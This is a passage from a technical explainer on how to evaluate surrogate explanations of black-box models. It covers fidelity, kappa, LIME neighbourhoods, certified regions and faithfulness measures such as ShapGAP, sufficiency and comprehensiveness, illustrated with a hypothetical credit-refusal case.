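Suppose version 4 would have refused a past borrower who repaid her loan. A surrogate that also refuses her has higher fidelity to version 4 than one that approves her, but it is less accurate about who repays.

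In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, accuracy and size separately in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their program, TREPAN, turns a network into a decision tree by querying the network. It first extends the branch with the largest estimated gain in fidelity, calculated as the share of cases that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those on which the branch disagrees with the network. A branch that receives 30% of cases and disagrees with the network on 20% of them scores 0.06, so TREPAN extends it before a branch that receives 5% and disagrees on half of them, which scores 0.025.

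An ordinary tree-building program has few examples to work with deep in the tree, because few cases reach those branches. TREPAN generates more examples, uses the network to classify them, and chooses each split using at least 1,000 cases. Craven and Shavlik limited TREPAN's trees to 15 splits and compared them with trees that C4.5, a standard program, had learned directly from the data.

| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
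|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On the promoter data, the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. Because there are only two possible answers, the figures imply that the tree corrected the network on about 6% of examples and made new mistakes on about 9%, both of which a fidelity score counts as failures.

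### Fitting and scoring a global surrogate

Developers still fit global surrogates as TREPAN did, to the black box's own outputs. Larkfield can include people it turned away, because it needs only version 4's output for each application, not a record of repayment. To score the surrogate fairly, the developer should compare the two models on inputs held out before fitting. Larkfield's developer fitted and scored the tree on the same 4,000 applications, so the 90% agreement may be slightly too high, although a tree with only three rules can memorise little.

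If the black box f and the surrogate g both give decisions, the usual measure is the agreement rate:

agreement = (1/N) Σ 1(g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ))

where N is the number of held-out inputs. This is the formula for forward accuracy, with the surrogate's decision in place of a person's prediction. If the two models give scores, a common measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the black box's average score. R² is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always giving the average, and negative for one that does worse.

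R² and the agreement rate can differ sharply. Suppose version 4 gives four applicants scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.21 and 0.44, and a surrogate gives them 0.06, 0.11, 0.19 and 0.42. The squared differences add up to 0.0010 and the squared deviations of version 4's scores from their average of 0.20 add up to 0.0902, so R² is 0.99. But the third applicant's score is above the refusal threshold of 0.20 in version 4 and below it in the surrogate, so the agreement rate is only 75%. A lender that uses the surrogate to explain decisions should report agreement on decisions, even if the surrogate produces scores.

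Papers use many other measures of fidelity. DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists F-scores, squared error and correlation in its catalogue of evaluation methods. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as a loss and warns readers that lower is better. A fidelity of 0.10 could therefore be excellent in one paper and very poor in another.

A surrogate can achieve perfect fidelity if its length does not matter. *NN2Rules* (2022) converts an entire network into a list of rules that always agrees with it. A shorter version of the list is easier to read but agrees less often, although the first few rules account for most of the fidelity. A developer can also raise fidelity by writing rules only for the easy cases, so the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) includes completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover, as a separate measure.

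All of these measures assess agreement between outputs, which Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) call external fidelity in *Through the looking glass*. A surrogate can do well on them even if it reaches the same outputs as the black box for different reasons.

### Why 94% agreement can be a poor result

Suppose a black box refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants. A surrogate refuses 60, of whom 50 are among those 100.

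| | Black box refuses | Black box approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate refuses | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Surrogate approves | 50 | 890 | 940 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The surrogate and the black box agree on 50 + 890 = 940 applicants, or 94%. But a surrogate that approved everyone would agree on 90% without containing any information about the model. Agreement is only 50% among the applicants the black box refuses, who are the ones who will receive letters. Half of those letters would cite rules under which the applicant should have got the loan.

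Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.94, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the surrogate refused 6% of applicants and the black box independently refused 10%. Both would refuse 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006 of applicants and both would approve 0.94 × 0.90 = 0.846, so pₑ is 0.852. Kappa is 0.088/0.148, or about 0.59. For the surrogate that approves everyone, kappa is zero.

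A different surrogate might refuse 140 people, including 90 of the 100. It would also disagree with the black box on 60 applicants.

| Surrogate | Agreement | Agreement on the black box's refusals | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 90% | 0% | 0 |
| Refuses 60, including 50 of the 100 | 94% | 50% | 0.59 |
| Refuses 140, including 90 of the 100 | 94% | 90% | 0.72 |

The surrogate that refuses 140 applicants is much better for writing refusal letters, but the agreement rate doesn't show this. Kappa ranks the two surrogates correctly here, but it combines both kinds of disagreement into one number, so it doesn't show how many refused applicants would get a false reason. DFKI's catalogue includes fidelity per class for data in which one answer is much more common than the other.

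Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes a score that makes the comparison with a trivial surrogate explicit:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

D is the average disagreement with the black box f, and r is a simple reference, such as approving everyone. Burger uses squared differences between probabilities. With plain decisions, D is the share of applicants on whom the two differ, so the surrogate that refuses 60 has a skill of 1 − 0.06/0.10 = 0.40. Larkfield's tree agrees with version 4 less often, 90% of the time, but if version 4 refuses a quarter of applicants, approving everyone would agree only 75% of the time. The tree's skill is then 1 − 0.10/0.25 = 0.60, so it captures more of its black box's behaviour than the surrogate with 94% agreement does.

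The simplest remedy is to publish all four counts, from which a reader can calculate any of these figures. The counts also show how much data each percentage is based on. If the 1,000 applicants are a random sample, the 94% is accurate to within about 1.5 points, but the 50% comes from only 100 people and could be off by ten points.

### How LIME weighs nearby cases

A global surrogate has to imitate the black box everywhere, which a short one often can't do. LIME, the method that fits a simple model around a single case, asks for less. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define its explanation of an input x as

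ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

which means the simple model g, out of a family G such as the linear models, that makes the sum of two terms as small as possible.

L is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates the black box near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

For each altered input z, LIME squares the difference between the black box's output and that of the simple model g. The input to g is z′, a simplified form of z that, for a text, lists which words are present.

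πₓ(z) is the neighbourhood weight, exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered input and the original. With the width σ set to 1, an input at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02, so the same error costs more than forty times as much at the closer input. If σ is 0.5, the weight at distance 0.5 falls to 0.37. The width therefore determines how much of the black box's behaviour g has to imitate.

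For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set the complexity penalty Ω(g) to infinity if g uses more than K words and to zero otherwise, so g can use at most K words. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks K words with the Lasso, a standard selection method, and then fits their weights.

A linear model cannot fit a black box well if the black box's output curves sharply even close to x. A good fit can also be impossible because the simplified form of the input leaves out what the black box relies on. For example, if a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", deleting patches of the picture will never reveal that it relies on the tint. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the fit on the altered inputs and showing the estimate to the user.

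They also note that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true if the surrogate matches the black box everywhere, but not if its fidelity is high only on average, as with Larkfield's tree, which is wrong about Pryce.

### Which inputs, and how close

The choice of neighbourhood affects the score and, according to *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021), also controls which part of the black box the surrogate imitates, and hence what the explanation means. If the neighbourhood around Pryce is so small that version 4 refuses every application in it, a surrogate fitted to the decisions can answer "refuse" every time. It would agree perfectly with version 4 in that neighbourhood, but she would learn nothing from it about what would get her the loan.

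A very wide neighbourhood causes the opposite problem. LIME's standard width for tables of data is 0.75√n, where n is the number of features. If Larkfield measures each feature in standard deviations, an application that differs from Pryce's by one standard deviation on all six features would still get 17% of the full weight under the formula above. Laugel, Renard and colleagues explain in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (2018) that LIME draws its altered inputs from across the whole range of the data, regardless of which case it is explaining, and relies on the weights to make the result local.

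Laugel and colleagues fitted LIME surrogates to three points in a simple two-dimensional dataset and measured each surrogate's fidelity within circles of increasing size around its point. Fidelity was significantly worse in the small circles than in the large ones. The surrogates matched the general shape of the black box's boundary but not its direction near each point.

Burger's November 2026 experiment shows how an average can hide this. Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose 50 locations near the network's decision boundary, and fitted a logistic surrogate around each. The inputs for fitting and testing each surrogate came from the same bell-shaped distribution around its location.

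| Distance from the explained point | Share of test inputs | Average squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall error is the average of the three regions' errors, weighted by each region's share of the inputs, so the region closest to the explained point hardly affects it. At the explained points, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. An error of that size would exceed the 0.07 gap between Pryce's score and the threshold. Burger deliberately picked points on the boundary, and a surrogate would probably do better where the network's output changes slowly.

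Some altered inputs could not belong to anyone. On US census records, Burger found that adding random noise independently to five numerical features produced impossible values 73% of the time, mostly negative capital gains or losses. The reason is simple. Most people have zero for both, noise makes each of them negative half the time, and so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Pryce has zero on-time rent payments and zero missed payments, so the same method would give her a negative count of one or the other in 75% of her altered applications. (LIME's own sampler, on a different set of six features, broke such constraints only 0.2% of the time.)

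Surrogates fitted to more realistic inputs may also agree better with the black box on real people. For each of 250 census records, Burger tested surrogates on the 50 most similar real records. The average squared error was 0.017 with LIME's own sampler and 0.006 when the altered inputs were copies of real neighbours' records. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

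Width also affects what the explanation contains. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that on a German credit dataset with 1,000 people and 20 features, a slight change in width could substantially change LIME's weights. Nobody knows the true local importance of a feature in a real black box, so we can't choose a width by checking which one gives the correct weights. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) recommends examining a range of neighbourhood sizes instead of fixing one in advance. Larkfield could report, for example, how far from Pryce a surrogate stays accurate.

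### Attempts to improve local fidelity

One approach is to generate the altered inputs near where the decision changes. Laugel and colleagues search outwards from the explained case until they find the nearest case with the opposite decision, then fit the surrogate around it. On a credit dataset, average local fidelity (where 1 is perfect) was 0.67 with standard LIME, 0.70 with a narrower width and 0.85 with their method. They scored all three in a small region around the explained case, so their method did not benefit from being tested where it had been fitted.

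*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) takes this further. The method makes slightly altered copies of the case, changes each one just enough to reverse the decision, then changes the result just enough to restore it. The two resulting points lie close together on opposite sides of the decision boundary, so a linear model fitted to many such pairs has to follow the boundary between them. In tests on 18 neural networks from six datasets, which include credit defaults, the method had the highest fidelity for 16 networks, ahead of LIME and three of its variants.

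Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, replace the straight-line surrogate with one that can bend because it joins several straight pieces. Their method, HF-LIME, draws inputs directly from a ball around the case, as the earlier method LEMON does, and then fits the surrogate to them. The figures below are typical errors in probability for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on a credit dataset with 15 features.

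| Width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| 1.0 | 0.169 | 0.150 | 0.074 |
| Standard (about 2.9) | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |

HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's across five datasets, three types of black box and six widths. It had the lowest or joint-lowest error in 88 of the 90 combinations.

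The comparison with LIME somewhat favors HF-LIME, because the test inputs came from the same kind of ball that HF-LIME and LEMON use for fitting, so the comparison with LEMON is fairer. The bends also make the explanation harder to read, since a feature may have a different weight on each side of a bend, and Shrestha and colleagues did not test whether people could follow the result.

Shrestha and colleagues found that LIME's error was smallest at the narrowest width, whereas Laugel and colleagues found the worst fidelity close to the case. These findings are compatible because the tests differed. Shrestha and colleagues refitted the surrogate for each width and tested it over a matching region, and the black box is easier to imitate over a small region. Laugel and colleagues left the surrogate unchanged and moved the test inputs closer to the case.

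### Certified regions

Better average fidelity still doesn't assure Pryce that the explanation is faithful in her own case. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) examine how far an existing explanation can be trusted. They look for the largest box around a case within which the explanation's fidelity never falls below a threshold, which they set at 0.75 in their main experiments. The box has a half-width w, so each feature may differ from its original value by up to w.

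Their program tests a box by running the black box on up to Q inputs inside it. If all of them pass, it tries a bigger box, often twice as wide, and if one fails, it tries a smaller one. No finite number of tests can cover every point, so the guarantee is a probability. With inputs drawn at random, the chance of finding a point whose fidelity is within a small margin ε of the worst in the region is at least

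1 − exp(−Q × F)

where F is the share of the region that consists of such points. If F is 1%, then 500 tests find one with a probability of at least 99.3%. If F is 0.01%, even 1,000 tests guarantee only a 9.5% chance. In practice nobody knows F, and Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the same tests, so "certified" means less here than it does for a mathematical proof about every point in the box.

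On HELOC, a set of home-equity credit records with 23 features, LIME's explanations usually held over much larger regions than those of the attribution method SHAP. SHAP typically matched the model exactly at the explained case but generalised less well. For one case, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the case itself, so its explanation had no region, while SHAP's had a small one. Reusing an explanation for other people inside its region cut the number of queries to the black box by about 80%.

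Conformal methods give another kind of guarantee. They use earlier cases to set a cut-off that a promised share of new cases, say 90%, will meet, provided the new cases resemble the earlier ones. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) applies this idea to explanations that highlight part of an image, where a higher confidence level requires higher fidelity. Versions that highlighted patches stayed closer to the promised level than versions that highlighted individual pixels.

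*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) argues that a lender or hospital needs to certify its explanations as well as its predictions, because predictions can remain reliable under conditions where the explanations have already failed. Its certificate sets a lower limit on how well the explanation represents the model and an upper limit on how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The guarantee covers new cases only if they differ from the old ones within set bounds, so a lender would have to renew it after a large change in its applicants.

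### Faithful to the model or to the data

High fidelity doesn't make a surrogate a good predictor. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, revised in February 2026, studies this with a linearity score:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

Here f is a neural network, g is the linear model that best approximates it, E is an average over inputs, and Var(f(x)) is the variance of the network's predictions. The score is the R² above, applied to a linear surrogate. A score near 1 means that a linear model can reproduce almost all of the variation in the network's predictions.

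For two datasets, Eshbaugh compared the network with a linear surrogate and with an ordinary linear model trained on the real outcomes. The last three columns give R² against those outcomes.

| Data | Linearity score | Ordinary linear model | Network | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial wave, x·sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

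The artificial wave was a check that the score is low when no straight line fits. On the insurance data, the network performed better than the ordinary linear model, but the surrogate performed worse than that model even though it imitated the network closely.

Eshbaugh attributes the loss to parts of the network's behaviour that the surrogate could not capture. That can explain why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the ordinary linear model, which is also limited to linear relationships. If the network predicted the true average cost for every kind of customer, the best linear imitation of it would be identical to the best linear fit to the costs. The gap of 0.11 between the surrogate and the ordinary linear model must therefore come from the network's own errors or from details of fitting and testing. The network's errors amount to only 0.13 of the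 variance in costs, so for them to explain the whole gap, a simple linear correction would have to be able to remove nearly all of them. That seems unlikely, so a small test set or a difference in fitting probably contributed.

Eshbaugh's third dataset contains California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network and surrogate on districts in the middle 80% by income. The linearity score, which measures the surrogate's fidelity to the network, was about 0.65 both in these districts and in the richest tenth, which was not used for training. The surrogate's price predictions were considerably less accurate than the network's in the middle range, but more accurate in the richest tenth. The fidelity score did not reveal this reversal, since it was nearly the same in both groups.

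Trees can be more accurate when trained to imitate a network than when trained directly on the data. This was true of TREPAN's trees in all four of Craven and Shavlik's tasks, though on the promoter task the difference was not statistically significant. A likely reason is that a network can label as many invented examples as the tree needs.

Fidelity limits how much accuracy a surrogate can lose. If it disagrees with the black box on 6% of cases, it can be at most six points less accurate. But a black box's advantage over a simple model may be smaller than that. On the voting data, the network was 3.0 points more accurate than the C4.5 tree, while the TREPAN tree disagreed with the network on 4.1% of cases. The TREPAN tree's 95.9% fidelity therefore did not guarantee that it would be more accurate than the C4.5 tree, though it kept about half of the network's advantage.

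Zhou argued in 2004 that researchers who extract rules from neural networks were confusing two goals. Those who use the network only as a tool for building an accurate, readable model should judge the rules by accuracy alone, while those who want to understand the network should judge them by fidelity alone. Wherever the network is wrong, a rule can match either the network or the truth, so beyond a certain point improving one score lowers the other. Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* makes the same case for programs that act in a changing environment, such as driving software. In one experiment, medium-sized decision trees that imitated a driving program avoided crashes about twice as well as the largest trees, although the largest reproduced more than 99.9% of the program's choices on unseen data.

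On this view, Eshbaugh's results show a mistake in how people use fidelity, not a fault in fidelity as a measure of agreement with a model. The mistake is to treat a close imitation of a model as evidence about the world. A Larkfield manager would make it by concluding from the surrogate tree that people with under six months in a job tend to default, since the tree only imitates version 4.

Zhou adds that if the goal is to understand the network, rules more accurate than the network are undesirable, because they hide its errors. Larkfield's tree approves Pryce, who has paid her rent on time for years, and it may well be right about her. That would be a reason to consider using the tree for lending decisions, but because it disagrees with version 4 about Pryce, it can't explain why version 4 refused her.

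## Faithfulness: whether an explanation gives the model's actual reasons

A surrogate can agree with a black box on every case in the data and still give the wrong reasons for its decisions. Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has a mortgage and whether they have home insurance, and in its files the applicants with a mortgage are exactly those with home insurance. The lender's black box approves applicants with a mortgage and ignores insurance. When a developer fits a surrogate tree to its decisions, the tree could split on either column because the two are identical, and it happens to split on insurance. The surrogate has 100% fidelity, both on the data used for fitting and on any held-out sample from the same files.

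An applicant with neither a mortgage nor home insurance then gets a refusal letter that gives her lack of insurance as the reason. She buys a policy, applies again and is refused again. Her second application is the first in which the two columns differ, so it is also the first for which the surrogate and the black box give different results.

The surrogate fails on faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model's output depends on. DFKI's catalogue calls this property internal fidelity and suggests measuring it by explaining both the surrogate and the black box and comparing the explanations. A developer might count how many features appear near the top of both models' attributions, or compare the input changes that would reverse each model's decision. Here the applicant would need a mortgage to reverse the black box's decision, but an insurance policy to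 reverse the surrogate's.

### ShapGAP: comparing the attributions of two models

Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, turn this comparison into a single number called ShapGAP. It relies on SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. To calculate them, imagine revealing an applicant's features to the model one at a time and noting how much each one changes the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. ShapGAP is the average distance between the two models' lists of Shapley values:

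ShapGAP = (1/N) Σ d(φ_f(xᵢ), φ_g(xᵢ))

Here φ_f(xᵢ) is the list for the black box on applicant i, φ_g(xᵢ) is the list for the surrogate, and d is a distance. In the talk *Navigating the Landscape of Explainable AI*, Mariotti (2023) gave two options for d: the straight-line distance and the cosine distance, which compares only the proportions of the two lists.

Suppose half of the applicants have a mortgage, and each model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The average output is 0.5. For an applicant with both a mortgage and insurance, SHAP attributes the black box's rise from 0.5 to 1 entirely to the mortgage, which gives the list (0.5, 0) for mortgage and insurance. The surrogate's list is (0, 0.5). The straight-line distance between the lists is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, and the cosine distance is 1, so ShapGAP measures a difference that the fidelity score does not.

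This result depends on how SHAP fills in the features not yet revealed. The interventional version takes their values from randomly chosen applicants, while the conditional version takes them only from applicants who match on the features revealed so far. In the conditional version, revealing that someone has insurance also reveals that they have a mortgage, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives (0.25, 0.25) for both models, so ShapGAP falls to zero.

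Researchers disagree about which version to use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers a model that uses only the first of two related features. The interventional version correctly gives the other feature zero, while the conditional version can give it credit. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), the interventional version can show whether a model relies on weight or on body-mass index, but it runs the model on less realistic inputs. In favour of the conditional version, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the argument that crediting features the model never uses can expose proxies, as when a lender's model uses neighbourhood in place of race.

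*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. In its lending experiment, where applicants wanted to know why the model made its prediction, interventional values better showed them how to change that prediction. In a biology experiment with a sparse model, conditional values found more of the true features. ShapGAP is supposed to measure faithfulness to a model, which favours interventional values. A ShapGAP figure means little unless its publisher says which version was used. ShapGAP may have another weakness, since *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) cites work arguing that even exactly computed SHAP scores can be unsatisfactory.

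Models that make the same predictions often have very different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between such models, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. In the paper's example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but prior convictions matter most in one (38%) and age in the other (42%).

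Models of the same type mostly agreed, but tree-based models agreed much less with linear ones. In a linear model, the SHAP value for income can't depend on the applicant's debts, but in a tree-based model it can. A surrogate is usually of a different type from its black box, so ShapGAP is likely to be well above zero in ordinary use.

Apart from estimation error, SHAP values depend only on the model's outputs and the data, so two models with the same output on every possible input would have the same values. If their values differ, their outputs must differ somewhere, perhaps in their scores or on combinations of features that the data doesn't contain. But *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that low agreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence that two models work by different causal mechanisms.

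*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compares feature rankings instead of the distances between attributions. The score is close to 1 if the surrogate preserves the original model's ranking, but it can change if the two models swap places in the formula.

Another check is to plant a feature whose effect is known. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) did this with a price feature, and the surrogate's SHAP values for it correlated at 0.961 with the true effect. Correlation does not measure agreement in scale, and the absolute sizes differed. The test also depends on the forecasting model having learned the planted effect correctly. A good result for one planted feature does not show that the attributions for other features are right.

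### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

ShapGAP requires two models to compare, but most measures of faithfulness test one explanation of one output. They alter the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies it should. In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for the output being explained. For a refusal, a higher score means stronger support for refusing.

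Infidelity, which dates from 2019, applies to feature attributions:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

I lists the amount subtracted from each feature. The predicted change in the score is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the feature's attribution in φ, and the actual change is s(x) − s(x − I). E is the average over many alterations. If the attributions predict a fall of 0.05 and the score falls by 0.08, the squared error for that alteration is 0.0009. Lower infidelity is better.

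The other two measures come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for language models, and apply to a rationale R, which is a set of features named as important without numbers:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because deleting the features it names should lower the model's score. Confusingly, it has low sufficiency, because sufficiency measures how much the score drops when only those features are kept, and that drop should be close to zero.

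Suppose a program is 95% confident that a film review is negative. The review calls the plot tedious and the acting wooden, but the rationale includes only "tedious". Given that word alone, the program is 90% confident, so sufficiency is 0.05, a good score because the word is enough to support the prediction. With the word deleted, confidence is still 88% because of "wooden", so comprehensiveness is only 0.07, a poor score because the prediction does not depend on the word.

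### A refusal with two complete grounds

Redundancy of this kind can reverse a ranking of explanations. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has both (a) missed payments and (b) debt payments above 40% of income, and anyone who has both (c) under six months in their job and (d) a credit history shorter than a year. The score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. One applicant has all four problems, but the lender's letter can list only two. The tester deletes a factor by treating that problem as absent.

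| Rationale | Score with only these factors | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these factors | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a, c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, b, c, d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rationale {a, b} has the best possible sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness, and {a, c} has the reverse. A letter that names a and b gives a complete reason for refusal, but an applicant who fixes both will still be turned down because of c and d. If she fixes a and c instead, she gets the loan, although those two problems alone would not have caused a refusal. Naming all four factors scores perfectly on both measures, so they conflict only because the letter is short.

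Infidelity can also rank two attributions in opposite orders, depending on which alterations the tester chooses. This can happen with an attribution that gives every factor 0 and one that gives every factor 0.25, which is each factor's Shapley value if the reference applicant has none of the problems.

| Attribution | Infidelity, removing one factor at a time | Infidelity, removing two at a time |
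|---|---|---|
| 0 for every factor | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 for every factor | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Removing any one factor leaves the other pair intact, so the score does not change, and an explanation that gives every factor zero importance looks perfect. But four of the six ways to remove two factors take one from each pair, which breaks both grounds for refusal. The explanation is completely wrong about those four.

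In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of the three measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features, and the full input scores 20. They test three attributions and use the two highest-rated features of each as its rationale.

| Attribution for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
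|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions is best on one measure. In the example, adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the reversals do not depend on a strange model.

### A common form for the measures

A developer who wants a good result could therefore pick whichever measure gives one. To make the choice open to scrutiny, Shanklin and colleagues write every measure in the same form:

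faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω; s)], over comparisons ω drawn from ν

The comparisons ν are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. The assessment rule ℓ determines which responses count in the explanation's favour. The aggregation A combines the results into one number, usually by averaging. The table shows eight existing measures in this form.

| Measure | Comparison inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
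|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random alterations | A small squared gap between the predicted and actual change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced by reference values | Larger falls in the score for sets with larger total attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | A large fall in the score | Mean |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features altered, in sets of growing size | A large fall in the score | Mean |
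| Prediction gap on important features | Top-ranked features altered by random noise | A large change in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | A score that stays high | Mean |
| Insertion AUC | Top-ranked features restored, in sets of growing size | A high score | Mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | All other features altered by random noise | Little change | Mean |

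Some measures are closely related. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve, for example, use the same assessment rule and aggregation and differ only in their comparisons. A rewritten version of a measure must rank all explanations exactly as the original does.

The form also requires the tester to choose the comparisons without looking at further scores from the model, and to base the assessment only on the scores for the original input and the comparison input. This excludes tests that change the model itself, such as those that remove features from the data and retrain the model.

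### One incomplete requirement or several rival ones

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that is incomplete until somebody specifies it for a particular use. Their argument has five premises:

1. To be faithful, an explanation has to be accurate about the model's behaviour.
2. Only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate.
3. Rationales and attributions don't come with a definite claim. A letter that names a and b may mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough to cause it. An attribution may predict how far the score would move, rank the features, or just pick out the top few.
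4. Someone therefore has to supply the claim, the alternatives it concerns and how strictly it must hold, and the explanation's purpose is what guides those choices.
5. The existing measures share a standard of accuracy, the model's scores, and differ in just these choices.

An experiment from October 2026 illustrates the third premise. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions for 116 features inside a language model by changing each feature's strength and measuring the effect on the output. With a linear classifier, SHAP values correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.256) but had no detectable correlation with their direction (−0.054). Whether those values are faithful therefore depends on whether a reader takes them to show importance or direction.

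Shanklin and colleagues consider two readings of the disagreement between measures. One is that researchers have competing concepts of faithfulness, much as people have competing concepts of fairness. Researchers would then disagree about which facts about a model are relevant to faithfulness. Some might require that the model's internal computation use the features an explanation names, while others might consider only what happens when those features are removed. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight measures rely on the same kind of fact, the model's scores on original and altered inputs.

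The measures disagree because they define different things, not because of measurement error. The common form reproduces each measure exactly, so estimation error cannot explain the disagreement. The four-factor example supports this, because every score in it is exact, yet sufficiency and comprehensiveness still disagree completely.

The reply about competing concepts is weaker. All eight measures rely on the model's scores because only such measures can be written in the common form. Suppose two programs both implement the four-factor rule. One checks a and b first and stops if both are present, while the other starts with c and d. The programs make the same decision for every applicant, so a rationale gets the same result for both programs on each of the eight measures. An engineer who has read the code may still hold that {a, b} was the actual reason in one program and {c, d} in the other.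 That would be a disagreement about what faithfulness is. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to measures for attributions and rationales of the kind they examined, and their argument holds up well within that limit.

They also accept that some choices, such as which values should replace the deleted features, could count as either specification or measurement. An auditor should therefore ask which measure fits the explanation's use, as Shanklin and colleagues do for US credit notices, instead of looking for one correct measure.

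### Tests on models with known reasons

A sound measure should give a perfect explanation a perfect score. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested this with decision trees, whose reasoning anyone can read. They trained one tree on each of two collections of 52,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. Each tree used the pixels as features and predicted a number that depended on how many of each shape were present.

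For 2,000 images from each collection, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built an explanation from the tree's own path. A pixel counted as important if the tree had checked it, and its weight depended on how well that check had separated the training examples. They then scored these explanations with infidelity, faithfulness correlation and two other measures. All four indicated that the explanations were unfaithful, and even the best score was 30% away from the value a perfect explanation should get. They concluded that the measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite earlier work in which none of ten measures performed perfectly on a different set of tests.

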